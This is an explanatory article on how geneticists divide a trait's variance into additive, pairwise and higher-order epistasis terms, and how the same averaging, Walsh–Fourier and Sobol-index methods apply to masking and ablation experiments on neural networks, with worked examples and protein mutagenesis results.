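# Dividing a neural network's output variance into additive and pairwise interaction terms, as in the genetics of epistasis

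## What epistasis means in genetics and what corresponds to it in a neural network

In genetics, epistasis is interaction between mutations, which means that one mutation's effect on a trait depends on which other mutations are present. Two mutations have no epistasis between them if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. To measure epistasis overall, geneticists divide the variance of a trait (its average squared distance from the mean) into a part explained by the average effects of single mutations, a part explained by interactions between pairs, and parts explained by interactions among larger combinations.

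Epistasis can be calculated for any system in which an experimenter can change several things separately and measure a number afterwards, including an artificial neural network. Researchers who study how a network produces its answers hide words in its input or switch off some of its components, first one at a time and then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Some of them now call the difference epistasis.

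### Two mutations in numbers

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A *site*, or locus, is a position in a gene or protein that can vary, and a *state*, or allele, is one of the values it can take. At a protein site, the states are amino acids. A *genotype* is one choice of state at every site under study, and *genotype space* is the set of all possible genotypes. The *phenotype* is the measured trait, such as how brightly a fluorescent protein glows.

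Suppose such a protein has two variable sites, with states a and A at one and b and B at the other, and suppose the four genotypes glow with these (invented) intensities:

| | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 12 |
| **A** | 16 | 26 |

Starting from ab, the change to A adds 6 and the change to B adds 2, so AB would be 18 if the effects were additive. The actual value is 26, so the epistasis between the two mutations is 8. This is a *reference-based* effect because it is measured from one chosen genotype, ab.

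The alternative is to count from the average. All four genotypes average 16. The two that contain A average 21, which gives A an *additive effect* of +5, and the two that contain B average 19, which gives B an additive effect of +3. If only these effects mattered, AB would glow at 16 + 5 + 3 = 24. It glows at 26, and the remaining 2 is the *pairwise interaction* of A and B. Effects measured from the average are called *reference-free*. The 8 and the 2 come from the same four measurements, but counting from ab assigns the whole misfit to AB, while counting from the average spreads it evenly over the four genotypes. With a third site there could also be a *third-order term*, which is whatever three states do together beyond their additive effects and pairwise interactions.

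### From masking to variance

The word originally had a narrower meaning. In *Facts Limiting the Theory of Heredity*, the British biologist William Bateson (1907) described the coat colours of mice. On his account, a gray mouse carries determiners for both gray and black, a black mouse lacks the one for gray, and a chocolate mouse lacks both. Gray therefore covers black, but Bateson could not call gray dominant, because dominance is a relation between two versions of the same hereditary factor and these were different factors. He proposed "epistatic" for a character that must be removed before the one beneath it, the "hypostatic" one, can show. Phillips (1998), in *The Language of Gene Interaction*, dates the noun "epistasis" to 1908 and traces the phenomenon to slightly earlier work on chicken combs, in which Bateson and Reginald Punnett found that one type of comb appeared only in birds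 with the recessive form of two separate factors.

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the term variance in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918). He wanted to show that discrete hereditary factors could produce a continuous trait like human height. When independent causes make a population vary, the squares of their standard deviations add, unlike the standard deviations themselves. Fisher therefore named the square the variance and proposed to give each cause its percentage of the total. Brothers' heights, for example, correlate at about 0.54, which he read as 54 percent of the variance being due to ancestry. He also warned against loose talk of a "percentage of causation", which confuses the individual with the population. The 54 percent describes differences in height among people, not the share of one man's height that comes from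 ancestry.

People and mice carry two copies of most genes, so a factor with two versions comes in three forms: two copies of one, two copies of the other, or one of each. Fisher fitted additive values to these forms by least squares, weighting each form by how often it occurs. Dominance is the deviation from this fit within a single factor. He named the deviation between factors "epistacy", acknowledging Bateson. Two factors give nine combinations and therefore nine deviations, but constraints among them leave only four free numbers. Fisher considered only pairs of factors, though he wrote that more complex connections "could doubtless exist". Even the four unknowns for a pair were more than the data of the day could determine.

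The invented protein above shows epistasis in Fisher's sense, because the effects of the two mutations don't simply add, but not in Bateson's, because neither mutation masks the other. Phillips points out that both senses then stayed in use for most of a century, largely because the people who used them rarely met. In much of the literature, Fisher's broader sense now includes Bateson's. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, for example, defines epistasis as the dependence of a mutation's effect on its context and treats masking as a special case.

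Fisher had left epistasis as a single remainder. In 1954 C. Clark Cockerham and Oscar Kempthorne each divided it into components. According to *Models and partition of variance for quantitative trait loci with epistasis*, Cockerham used orthogonal contrasts, which are comparisons that don't overlap, so their variances add up. He used them to separate the interaction of two additive effects at a pair of loci from the interactions that involve dominance, and then extended the method to many loci. Kempthorne extended it to loci with more than two alleles.

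Both extensions matter for proteins, where a site can have 20 states and an experiment may cover a dozen sites. A protein sequence has only one state at each site, however, so there is no dominance, and the variance components are just the additive, pairwise, third-order and higher terms. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) uses Fisher's framework in this form. In the invented protein, the total variance is 38, of which the additive effects account for 34 and the pairwise interaction for 4.

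### Building every combination

Interactions are hard to measure in a natural population. According to Phillips, Fisher worried that the number of possible genotypes soon exceeds the number of living individuals, so most combinations never occur. Laboratories can avoid this problem for a few sites at a time through *combinatorial mutagenesis*, in which they build every combination of the chosen states at those sites and measure each one.

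Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, analysed one of the largest such libraries. The protein is a reconstruction of an ancient hormone receptor, a molecule that binds DNA and switches genes on. Four sites in the part that touches the DNA could each hold any of the 20 amino acids, which makes 20⁴ = 160,000 genotypes. The experimenters put the library into yeast cells that glow when the receptor binds its DNA target and switches on a gene for a fluorescent protein. They then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced them to see which variants glowed. They did this for two DNA targets. Because the raw brightness values were noisy, Metzger and colleagues classed each variant on each target as a null, weak or strong activator for their analysis.

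Because the library is complete, each amino acid at a given site occurs in 8,000 of the genotypes, and each pair of amino acids at two sites occurs in 400. Each additive effect is therefore a mean over 8,000 backgrounds rather than a comparison between two individual proteins, and measurement errors largely cancel. But complete libraries grow quickly as sites are added. A fifth site would have increased this one to 3.2 million genotypes, so most combinatorial studies have tried only two states per site. The 20 datasets that Park and colleagues gathered have 3 to 16 sites, 2 to 20 states per site, and 32 to 160,000 genotypes.

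### The same experiment on a network

A neural network takes an *input*, such as an image or a sentence, encoded as numbers. Layer by layer, it multiplies these by stored weights, sums the results and passes them through simple nonlinear functions. Every number it computes along the way is an *activation*. A language model ends by producing a score, or logit, for each word or piece of a word that might come next. These outputs number in the tens of thousands, but a variance partition applies to only one, so the experimenter picks a *scalar output*: one logit, the difference between two, or the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the actual next word.

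A *feature* is whatever the experimenter perturbs. It may be part of the input, such as a word or an image patch, or part of the network, such as an attention head (a component that moves information from one position in the text to another), a row of weights, or a direction among the activations. Input features are usually perturbed with a *mask*, a list that marks each feature as kept or hidden. A ten-word sentence has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, each producing one version of the sentence.

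*Ablation* is the internal counterpart. The sentence stays the same, but the experimenter replaces one component's contribution with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with activations pasted in from the same component on a different input. These are different interventions. Where pasting and zeroing had effects of different sizes on the same components, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) treats the gap as a real difference between the two operations and doesn't use either as an estimate of the other. A network feature's state is therefore well specified only when we know what replaced it.

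*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a small example with the same structure as the invented protein. The model is GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each prompt says that an event lasted from one year to another, and the model has to supply the last two digits of the second year. The features are two of the model's feed-forward blocks, MLP1 and MLP2, and the scalar output is a difference between logits. Ablating MLP1 alone lowers the output by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 alone lowers it by 0.517. If the effects were additive, ablating both would lower it by 0.891. The measured drop is 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216. The paper's explanation is that the blocks overlap, with MLP2 partly compensating for MLP1 and each block mattering more once the other is gone. The intact model corresponds to ab, so this is a reference-based measurement. *Structure is not mechanism*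 (2026), a study of rows of weights in text and genomic models, does the same subtraction and calls the result "pairwise epistasis".

The whole correspondence fits in a few lines.

| Genetics | Neural network | In the receptor library | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site (locus) | Feature | One of four positions | MLP1 or MLP2 |
| State (allele) | Perturbation state | One of 20 amino acids | Intact or ablated |
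| Genotype | Perturbed input | One of 160,000 sequences | A prompt run with one setting of both blocks |
| Phenotype | Scalar output | Activation of the fluorescent gene | Logit difference |
| Population | Sampling distribution | All genotypes, equally weighted | The chosen prompts and settings |

"Perturbed input" is a slight stretch in the last column, since ablation leaves the prompt alone and perturbs the network that reads it.

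The analogy is almost literal when a network's input features are loci and its output is a phenotype. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) reports training such a network on simulated data, so the true effects were known and the results could be checked against them. The network was designed so that, for any single genotype, its output is exactly a weighted sum of the input features. According to Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), averaging these weights over the test genotypes recovered the additive effects, and averaging over genotype combinations for each pair of loci recovered the pairwise interactions. This worked even with considerable simulated environmental noise. It is good evidence that genetic effects can be recovered from a trained network, but this was an easy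 case because the data already specified the loci and their states.

### What the genetic method takes for granted

The partition rests on four assumptions, which geneticists seldom need to spell out.

Each site has a finite number of possible states. The additive effect of lysine at a site is the mean over all genotypes with lysine there, and that mean makes sense because lysine is one of 20 options and so appears in many genotypes. In a neural network where the states are "kept" and "masked", there are only two options.

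The sites are known before the experiment starts. In the receptor library, three of the four had changed during the protein's evolution, and the fourth varies among its close relatives. Choosing them took judgement, but the chemistry of the protein chain determines where one position ends and the next begins.

An average also needs weights, so the sampling distribution has to be specified. Fisher weighted genotypes by their frequency in a population, whereas the receptor analysis weights them equally. The effects depend on these weights. In the invented protein, switching from a to A adds 6 when b is present and 14 when B is present, so the average effect is 10 if b and B are equally common. If B were rare, the average would be close to 6.

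Finally, the analyst has to choose the scale on which effects are expected to add. Suppose two mutations each double a phenotype from 10 to 20, and together raise it to 40. They interact on the original scale, where adding their effects predicts 30, but not on a logarithmic scale. Park and colleagues handle this by fitting a *link function*, an S-shaped curve that converts a sum of effects into the measured phenotype and flattens at the instrument's limits. The same choice arises in a neural network, where an experimenter can record a single run as a logit, a probability or a loss.

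## Dividing variance into additive, pairwise and third-order parts

After choosing the features, their states, the weights and the output scale, an experimenter can compute the partition using only averages and subtractions. The steps used for the invented protein work for any number of features and states.

### Each term as an average

Write y for the output, and suppose for now that every combination of states counts equally. Park and colleagues define the terms in order of size:

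- Global mean: e₀ = the mean of y over all combinations.
- Additive effect: eᵢ(s) = the mean of y where feature i has state s, minus e₀.
- Pairwise interaction: eᵢⱼ(s, t) = the mean of y where i has state s and j has state t, minus [e₀ + eᵢ(s) + eⱼ(t)].
- Third-order term: eᵢⱼₖ(s, t, u) = the mean of y where i, j and k have states s, t and u, minus [e₀ + the three additive effects + the three pairwise interactions].

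The term for a larger group is likewise the group's mean output minus everything its smaller subsets predict. With n features, a group of n specifies a single combination, so its mean is that combination's output. Adding all the terms that apply to a combination therefore gives its output exactly, and the sum is approximate only when some terms are left out.

The definitions are needed because many other sets of numbers would reproduce the same outputs. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a nearly minimal example with one site, where state A has an output of 0 and state B an output of 2. A constant of 0 with effects of 0 and 2 fits these outputs, and so does a constant of 7 with effects of −7 and −5. If the effects at the site must average to zero, the only solution is a constant of 1 with effects of −1 and +1, which are the reference-free effects. Pairwise terms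 allow many more ways to change the parameters while keeping the same outputs. For four sites with 20 amino acids each, the size of the receptor library, a pairwise model has 2,481 parameters. A formula in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives 238 independent ways to shift them without changing any prediction.

A variance share would be meaningless if variation could be moved freely between the additive and interaction terms. *Neural Decomposition* (Märtens and Yau, 2020) fits separate networks for the additive and interaction parts of a model. It notes that a network for a pair of inputs can represent a function of just one of them if its weights on the other are zero. Without a constraint, the interaction part can therefore absorb variation that single features would explain. The paper prevents this by requiring each interaction to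 average to zero over each of its inputs, which the definitions above already ensure.

### Eight outputs worked through

Take three features that can each be −1 or +1, which might stand for masked and kept, and let the output be

5 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂x₃

An experimenter who didn't know this formula would see only the outputs in the last column of the table below. The two columns before it show the predictions from the additive effects alone and from the additive effects plus the pairwise interactions.

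| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Additive prediction | With pairs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |

The eight outputs average 5, which is e₀. The four with x₁ = +1 average 7 and the four with x₁ = −1 average 3, so the additive effects of x₁ are +2 and −2. The same calculation gives +1 and −1 for x₂. For x₃ both averages are 5, so it has no additive effect.

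When x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the outputs are 8.5 and 9.5, with a mean of 9. The additive prediction is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, so the pairwise interaction is +1. Across all four combinations of x₁ and x₂, the interaction equals the product x₁x₂, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The pairwise interactions involving x₃ are zero. For instance, when x₁ and x₃ are both +1, the mean output is 7, which matches the additive prediction.

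The output is 9.5 when all three features are +1. The mean, the additive effects and the pairwise interaction add up to 9, so the third-order term is 0.5. The eight outputs are therefore enough to recover every coefficient in the formula.

### Why the variances add

The variances of the terms add up to the total variance because the terms are uncorrelated with one another. They are uncorrelated because each term averages to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. For example, additive effects of +2 and −2 average to 0. For a pair, we can hold feature i at state s and average eᵢⱼ(s, t) over every t. The means for the pairs average to the mean for s, and the effects eⱼ(t) average to zero. This leaves the mean for s, minus e₀, minus eᵢ(s), which is zero by the definition of eᵢ(s). The same argument works for triples.

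Any two terms that belong to different groups of features have zero covariance. At least one of the groups contains a feature that the other lacks. Averaging the product of the two terms over that feature first gives zero, because the term without the feature stays constant while the term with it averages to zero. The product's average over all features is therefore also zero, and since both terms have a mean of zero, this average is their covariance. The variance of the sum of all the terms is therefore the sum of their variances.

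The proof needs the features to vary independently, because the average over t must use the same frequencies whichever state s is present. The states don't have to be equally common, as long as the averages use their actual frequencies. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) notes that when features are correlated, the variances of the parts don't add up to the total variance.

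Park and colleagues turn this into a formula for features with q equally common states. An effect of order k applies to one combination in qᵏ, so an effect of size e contributes e²/qᵏ to the variance. In the example, the two effects of x₁ contribute (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The two effects of x₂ contribute 1, the four pairwise interactions of x₁ and x₂ together contribute 1, and the eight third-order terms contribute 0.25, for a total of 6.25. Calculating the variance directly from the eight outputs gives the same result, since their squared distances from the mean of 5 add up to 50, and 50/8 = 6.25. Additive effects account for 5/6.25 = 80% of the variance, pairwise interactions for 16% and third-order terms for 4%.

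That 80% is a maximum, because Park and colleagues show that a reference-free model cut off at any order explains as much variance as any linear model of that order can. The method attributes as much variance as possible to the lower orders, and interactions account only for the variance that those orders leave unexplained.

### Walsh–Fourier coefficients

For features coded −1 and +1 there is a shortcut. To find the coefficient of x₁, multiply every output by its value of x₁ and take the average:

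(−2.5 − 3.5 − 3.5 − 2.5 + 5.5 + 4.5 + 8.5 + 9.5)/8 = 16/8 = 2

The third-order coefficient is the average after multiplying every output by x₁x₂x₃ instead, which gives 4/8 = 0.5. These averages are Walsh–Fourier coefficients, a standard tool of theoretical computer science. O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that any function of n such features has exactly one Walsh–Fourier expansion, with one coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ groups of features, including the empty group. The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant.

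His proof that the products are uncorrelated is shorter than the general one. Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₂x₃ leaves only x₃, because each shared feature appears twice and its square is always 1. Any leftover product is +1 in half the combinations and −1 in the other half, so it averages to zero.

With two states, the coefficients and the reference-free effects carry the same information. The coefficient of x₁ is 2, and the additive effects of its two states are +2 and −2. With more states, each effect combines several coefficients. Park and colleagues explain that a Fourier analysis of 20 amino acids recodes each site into 19 coordinates, so the effect of one amino acid becomes a signed sum of 19 coefficients, and one pairwise interaction becomes a signed sum of 361. They prefer reference-free effects because these keep one number per amino acid and one per pair.

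Experimenters often code a mask as 0 for hidden and 1 for kept. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) converts these values to −1 and +1 with the substitution 2x − 1 before forming the products. Without this step, the products would give effects measured from the fully masked input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines interactions in masked language-model inputs by the same transform, except that a kept feature counts as −1. This reverses the sign of the additive and third-order coefficients but leaves every squared coefficient, and so every variance share, unchanged.

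One of O'Donnell's examples is a useful warning about the order in which terms appear. The majority vote of three features, which is +1 if at least two of them are +1 and −1 otherwise, equals

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Squaring the coefficients gives 75% additive variance, no pairwise variance and 25% third-order variance. The lecture notes give one half for each of the two nonzero orders, which is an error, because the three additive coefficients are each ½ and their squares sum to ¾. An experimenter who fitted pairwise terms, found no improvement and stopped there would miss a quarter of the variance.

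### Functional ANOVA, Sobol indices and mean dimension

Statisticians call this division functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace it to Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969, and say it became well known in statistics after Efron and Stein used it in 1981. Hoyt and Owen use the recursive definition given above, in which each term is an average minus the terms for its smaller subsets. This definition applies to any independent inputs, including continuous ones.

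From the variance of each term, statisticians compute Sobol indices, which measure how much a feature or a group of features matters. The closed index of a feature is the share of variance from its additive effect alone. Its total index is the share from every term that contains it, interactions included. For the three-feature example:

| Feature | Closed index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4/6.25 = 64% | 5.25/6.25 = 84% |
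| x₂ | 1/6.25 = 16% | 2.25/6.25 = 36% |
| x₃ | 0% | 0.25/6.25 = 4% |
| Sum | 80% | 124% |

Anyone ranking features by their average effects would discard x₃, although changing it always moves the output by 1. Its total index includes this influence. When features are independent, a feature's total index is zero only if the output doesn't depend on that feature.

The total indices add up to more than 100% because each pairwise interaction counts twice, once for each of its features, and each third-order term counts three times. That sum is the *mean dimension*, the average order of the terms when each order counts in proportion to its variance share. For the example it is

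1 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 1.24

An additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and a function consisting of a single interaction among all d of its features has a mean dimension of d.

Mean dimension is popular because it takes little computation. A function of d features has 2ᵈ − 1 variance components, but computing its mean dimension requires only the d total indices and the overall variance. Hoyt and Owen estimate each total index by drawing a random input, redrawing one feature and taking half the average squared change in the output. In the example, redrawing x₃ gives the same value half the time and otherwise changes the output by 1. The average squared change is therefore 0.5, and the total index is half of that, 0.25, as found before.

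With N random starting inputs and d features, the simplest version of this method needs 2Nd runs. A scheme called winding stairs changes one feature after another and uses each output twice, so it needs only Nd + 1. This reuse can make the estimates less accurate, because one extreme output then distorts the estimates for several features. But winding stairs worked best on a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Hoyt and Owen found mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0 for the ten scores that the network computes just before its final step. They conclude that the network mostly uses pixels one, two or three at a time.

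The mean dimension of 2.0 rules out large interactions among very many pixels, since terms of order 100 or more could hold at most about 1% of the variance without pushing the average above 2. It is much weaker evidence about low orders, because a mean dimension of 2 could come from purely pairwise variance or from variance that is half additive and half third-order. The Ishigami function, a standard test case used by Hahn and colleagues, illustrates the problem. It has three inputs and a single interaction, between two of them. Its mean dimension is 1.24, the same as in the example here, and a network they trained on it averaged 1.241. Since the function has no third-order term, its variance must be about 76% additive and 24% pairwise, compared with 80% additive, 16% pairwise and 4% third-order in the example. How much a network relies on triples should therefore be measured from the variance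 shares themselves.

### Estimating the shares from part of the data

An experimenter can test all eight combinations of three two-state features, but 64 such features have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so the experimenter has to estimate their terms from a sample. The usual method is to fit a model with only additive terms, add pairwise and then third-order terms, and compare how well each model predicts combinations it was not fitted to. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, describe a spectrum of such models, which become harder to interpret with each added order but can represent any function once enough orders are included.

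The score for each model is its held-out R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the outputs from their mean)

Both sums are taken over combinations not used in fitting. R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model no better than the mean, and negative for a worse one. In the three-feature example, the additive predictions miss four outputs by 0.5 and four by 1.5. The squared errors add up to 10 and the total sum of squares is 50, so R² is 0.80. With the pairwise interaction, every error is 0.5 and R² rises to 0.96. Adding the third-order term raises it to 1. With enough data, each added order raises R² by that order's share of the variance.

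Leaving the higher orders out of a model is safe because the terms are uncorrelated. As long as the sample is random, interactions act like random scatter around an additive model's predictions and don't bias its coefficients. Park and colleagues tested this on simulated data with four sites, ten states per site and only third-order effects, passed through an S-shaped link function. The additive and pairwise models correctly explained none of the variance, and the third-order model explained all of it.

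Larger models have so many coefficients that they can fit chance patterns in the sample. Park and colleagues therefore use an L1 penalty (LASSO), minimising the squared error plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A coefficient stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset its penalty, and many small ones become exactly zero. They choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation, splitting the genotypes into parts, predicting each part from the others, and keeping the strength that predicts best.

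Held-out prediction also avoids counting measurement noise as high-order interaction. One alternative is to measure every combination, compute every coefficient and add up the squares at each order. When features have two states, however, noise adds the same expected amount to every squared coefficient, and most coefficients belong to high orders. With 16 such features there are 65,536 coefficients, and only 696 of them are additive, pairwise or third-order. This method would therefore count about 99% of the noise as interactions among four or more features. This noise can't predict new measurements, so it doesn't raise a held-out R².

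A network that gives the same output every time it runs on the same input has no measurement noise. Any error in a third-order model of it must come from higher-order terms, an unsuitable link function, or too few runs to estimate the terms. More runs can separate the last cause from the others. When Butler and colleagues increased the number of masks, the accuracy of an additive LASSO levelled off while that of a model with interactions kept improving, so the additive model was limited by missing terms rather than by too little data.

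### What the test for third-order terms can miss

A small gain from third-order terms may only mean that the sample was too small to estimate them well. In the simulation with only third-order effects, Park and colleagues also fitted the models to a random 40% of the genotypes. The held-out R² of the third-order model fell from 1 to 0.76, although third-order effects still caused all the variance. When data are scarce, the gain is closer to a lower bound on the third-order share of variance than to an estimate of it.

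Even an accurate share of the variance is an average over all combinations, so it can hide strong effects that occur in only a few. A third-order effect of three particular amino acids applies to one genotype in 8,000. If it is ten times as large as the standard deviation of the phenotype, it still contributes only 100/8,000, or 1.25%, of the variance. Predictions without the third-order term would be useless for the genotypes that carry those three amino acids.

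The same thing can happen with two-state features. In the example, the model with pairs is off by 0.5 on every output, which leaves a variance of 0.25. In a larger system, a model could be off by 5 on one combination in a hundred, exact on the rest, and leave the same variance. R² alone therefore doesn't show whether the errors are small and widespread or large and rare.

The individual errors are worth checking too. Park and colleagues flag a genotype as a candidate for strong higher-order epistasis if the pairwise model's prediction is off by more than 20% of the phenotype's range. In the example the range is 7 and the largest error is 0.5, or about 7% of the range, so nothing would be flagged. However, a noisy measurement can produce a large error without any interaction, and in a network study the check covers only the combinations that somebody has run. For example, random masks that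 keep half the words will almost never show an interaction among three words that appears only when nearly everything else is hidden.

### The number of terms and the use of sparsity

A set of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. If each feature has 20 states, each pair has 400 possible interactions and each triple has 8,000.

| Order | 64 features, two states | 64 sites, 20 states |
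|---|---|---|
| Additive | 64 | 1,280 |
| Pairwise | 2,016 | 806,400 |
| Third-order | 41,664 | 333,312,000 |

The two-state column has one coefficient for each group of features, and the other has one effect for each choice of states, as Martí-Gómez and colleagues count them. Ordinary least squares needs at least as many runs as coefficients. A third-order model of 64 two-state features has 43,745 coefficients, including the constant, so it would need at least that many runs for a single input, and considerably more for good estimates.

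Estimation becomes feasible if the model is sparse, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero. The number of runs needed then depends mainly on how many coefficients matter, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible coefficients. Butler and colleagues use this reasoning to set their sample sizes at 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of features. For 64 features, that is 768 to 3,072 runs. They present the formula as a heuristic because the theorems behind it don't strictly apply to their setting.

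The evidence for sparsity is good in both fields. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients predicted the masked outputs as well as their full fitted model did on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. By comparison, the shortest reviews in the sentiment task have 256 words, which form more than 2.7 million triples. In 19 of their 20 protein datasets, Park and colleagues needed between 6 and 44 terms to explain 90% of the variance. The exception was a protein whose sites the original experimenters had picked because they interact.

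Sparsity is still an assumption, however, and fitting with an L1 penalty won't always reveal when it is false. If a 4% third-order share were spread evenly over all 41,664 triples, each triple would hold about a millionth of the variance. The penalty would set nearly all of them to zero, and the fitted model would look sparse even though the network was not.

Even when only a few terms matter, a small sample may not find them. Two of the antibody datasets that Park and colleagues analysed each cover 65,536 genotypes. In one, a random sample of 99 genotypes was enough to predict 90% of the variance in the rest. The other is at least as simple, since ten additive effects explain 90% of its variance, but finding those effects took about 16,000 genotypes. In that dataset, 99.9% of the antibodies bound too weakly for the instrument to detect, so almost every measurement returned the same value.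 A network output that stays at its minimum under most masks would cause the same difficulty.

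## What protein mutagenesis found at each order

In most proteins where experimenters have thoroughly measured combinations of mutations, additive effects and pairwise interactions account for nearly all the variance. But this evidence comes mainly from small groups of sites. Studies that change many more sites at once sometimes find a larger role for interactions among three or more sites.

### The ancestral receptor

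The receptor library has 320,000 combinations of protein and DNA target, counting both targets. Metzger and colleagues classed 1,342 of these as strong activators, 3,166 as weak ones and the rest as null. Their model gives each protein a genetic score, the sum of its additive, pairwise and third-order effects, and an S-shaped function turns the score into a probability for each activity class. Every effect has two versions, one for binding DNA in general and one for preferring one target over the other.

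Additive effects explain more than half of the variance in the genetic score. Pairwise interactions and the overall difference between the protein's two binding targets explain nearly all the rest, and third-order terms explain 2%. Additive effects matter most for binding in general, but pairwise interactions explain most of the preference for one target over the other.

Four sites with 20 possible amino acids each give 80 additive effects, 2,400 pairwise interactions and 32,000 third-order terms. The model has two versions of each, for a total of nearly 69,000 possible terms. Reaching 99% of the variance takes more than 7,000 of them, including every additive effect, over 80% of the pairwise interactions and 5% of the third-order terms. That 5% is 3,200 terms, nearly half of those needed, even though all the third-order terms together account for only 2% of the variance.

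Metzger and colleagues left out fourth-order terms because they couldn't tell them apart from measurement error. With four sites, each fourth-order term applies to a single protein, so any error in measuring that protein becomes part of the term. The 2% is therefore a share of the variance that the model explains, and it doesn't limit how large fourth-order epistasis could be.

The model predicts the right activity class 99.5% of the time, but a model that always predicted null would be right about 98.6% of the time. A better measure is the deviance explained, a counterpart of R² for models that predict classes, which is 0.86. The remaining 0.14 is measurement error, fourth-order epistasis or a mixture of the two.

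### Twenty datasets

Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins, transcription factors, viral surface proteins and bacterial toxin–antitoxin pairs. They accepted a dataset only if repeated measurements agreed closely and it covered at least 40% of the possible genotypes. With an S-shaped link function in every model, the held-out R² values were:

| Highest order in the model | Median across 20 datasets | Spread |
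|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.91 | Above 0.75 in 16 datasets, at most 0.97 |
| Pairwise | 0.96 | At least 0.92 |
| Third-order | Gain of 0.02 | Gain of at most 0.04 |

Proteins differ considerably within this pattern. One antibody's binding to an influenza strain shows almost no epistasis, and three of its 16 variable sites account for most of the variation in binding. In a green fluorescent protein, pairwise interactions account for 38% of the variance and additive effects for 57%. Most of that variance comes from five sites around the part of the molecule that emits light.

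The medians summarize 20 datasets, which cover fewer than 20 independent proteins. The datasets come from 13 libraries, some of which the original experimenters tested against several binding partners. Eight of the datasets come from three antibodies.

In two of the datasets, the gain from adding third-order terms is also a very poor measure of third-order epistasis. These datasets have three sites with 20 amino acids each, so each third-order term belongs to one genotype, and a model can hardly learn the term if that genotype is held out. The variance that the pairwise model leaves unexplained, at most 8%, is a better upper limit on third-order epistasis in these datasets.

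### Evidence for larger high-order shares

One of the 20 datasets has also been used as evidence for higher-order epistasis. It covers GB1, a 56-amino-acid section of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, measured over 93% of the 160,000 amino-acid combinations at four of its sites. They had picked a region with strong epistasis, and 12 of the protein's 20 strongest positive pairwise interactions are among these four sites.

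They then took sets of 16 genotypes, each containing the natural protein, one quadruple mutant and the 14 intermediates between them, and computed the Walsh–Fourier coefficients of each set. Additive and pairwise terms explain most of the variance in most of the 109,235 complete sets, but a small number depend heavily on higher-order terms.

Those cases mostly involve sites 39, 41 and 54, whose side chains meet in the protein's core. Changing site 41 to leucine and site 54 to histidine produces positive epistasis when site 39 holds isoleucine, but negative epistasis when it holds the bulkier tyrosine or tryptophan. Wu and colleagues attribute this at least partly to crowding. Beneficial variants are most common when the three amino acids have a combined volume of roughly 200 to 300 cubic ångströms, and become rarer above that. Whether a large side chain fits depends on the size of both its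 neighbours, so pairwise terms can't fully describe the effect.

The pairwise model of Park and colleagues predicts at least 92% of the variance in the GB1 library. This is compatible with strong interactions in a few combinations, which add little to the variance across 160,000 genotypes.

Other studies report larger shares. In *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories* (2017), Sailer and Harms analysed six sets of five mutations, each with all 32 combinations. Epistasis of all orders together accounts for between 6.0% and 32.2% of the variation in fitness. In the set with the least epistasis, additive terms account for 94.0% of the variation, pairwise terms for 3.8%, third-order terms for 1.2%, fourth-order terms for 0.9% and fifth-order terms for 0.1%. Their companion paper, *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (2017), covers seven sets. After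 correcting for nonlinear scale, it puts the share of third-order and higher terms at 2.2% to 31.0%, with a mean of 12.7%.

Four of these six sets are poor evidence about proteins, though, because they combine mutations scattered across a bacterium's genome or on different chromosomes of a fungus. In the other two, the mutations all lie within a single protein.

Noise can also be mistaken for high-order epistasis in such small sets. Sailer and Harms checked for this. In the set with the least epistasis, they could distinguish every order except the fifth from noise, so their high-order terms are probably real. Part of the remaining disagreement with Park's results comes from the choice of reference and scale.

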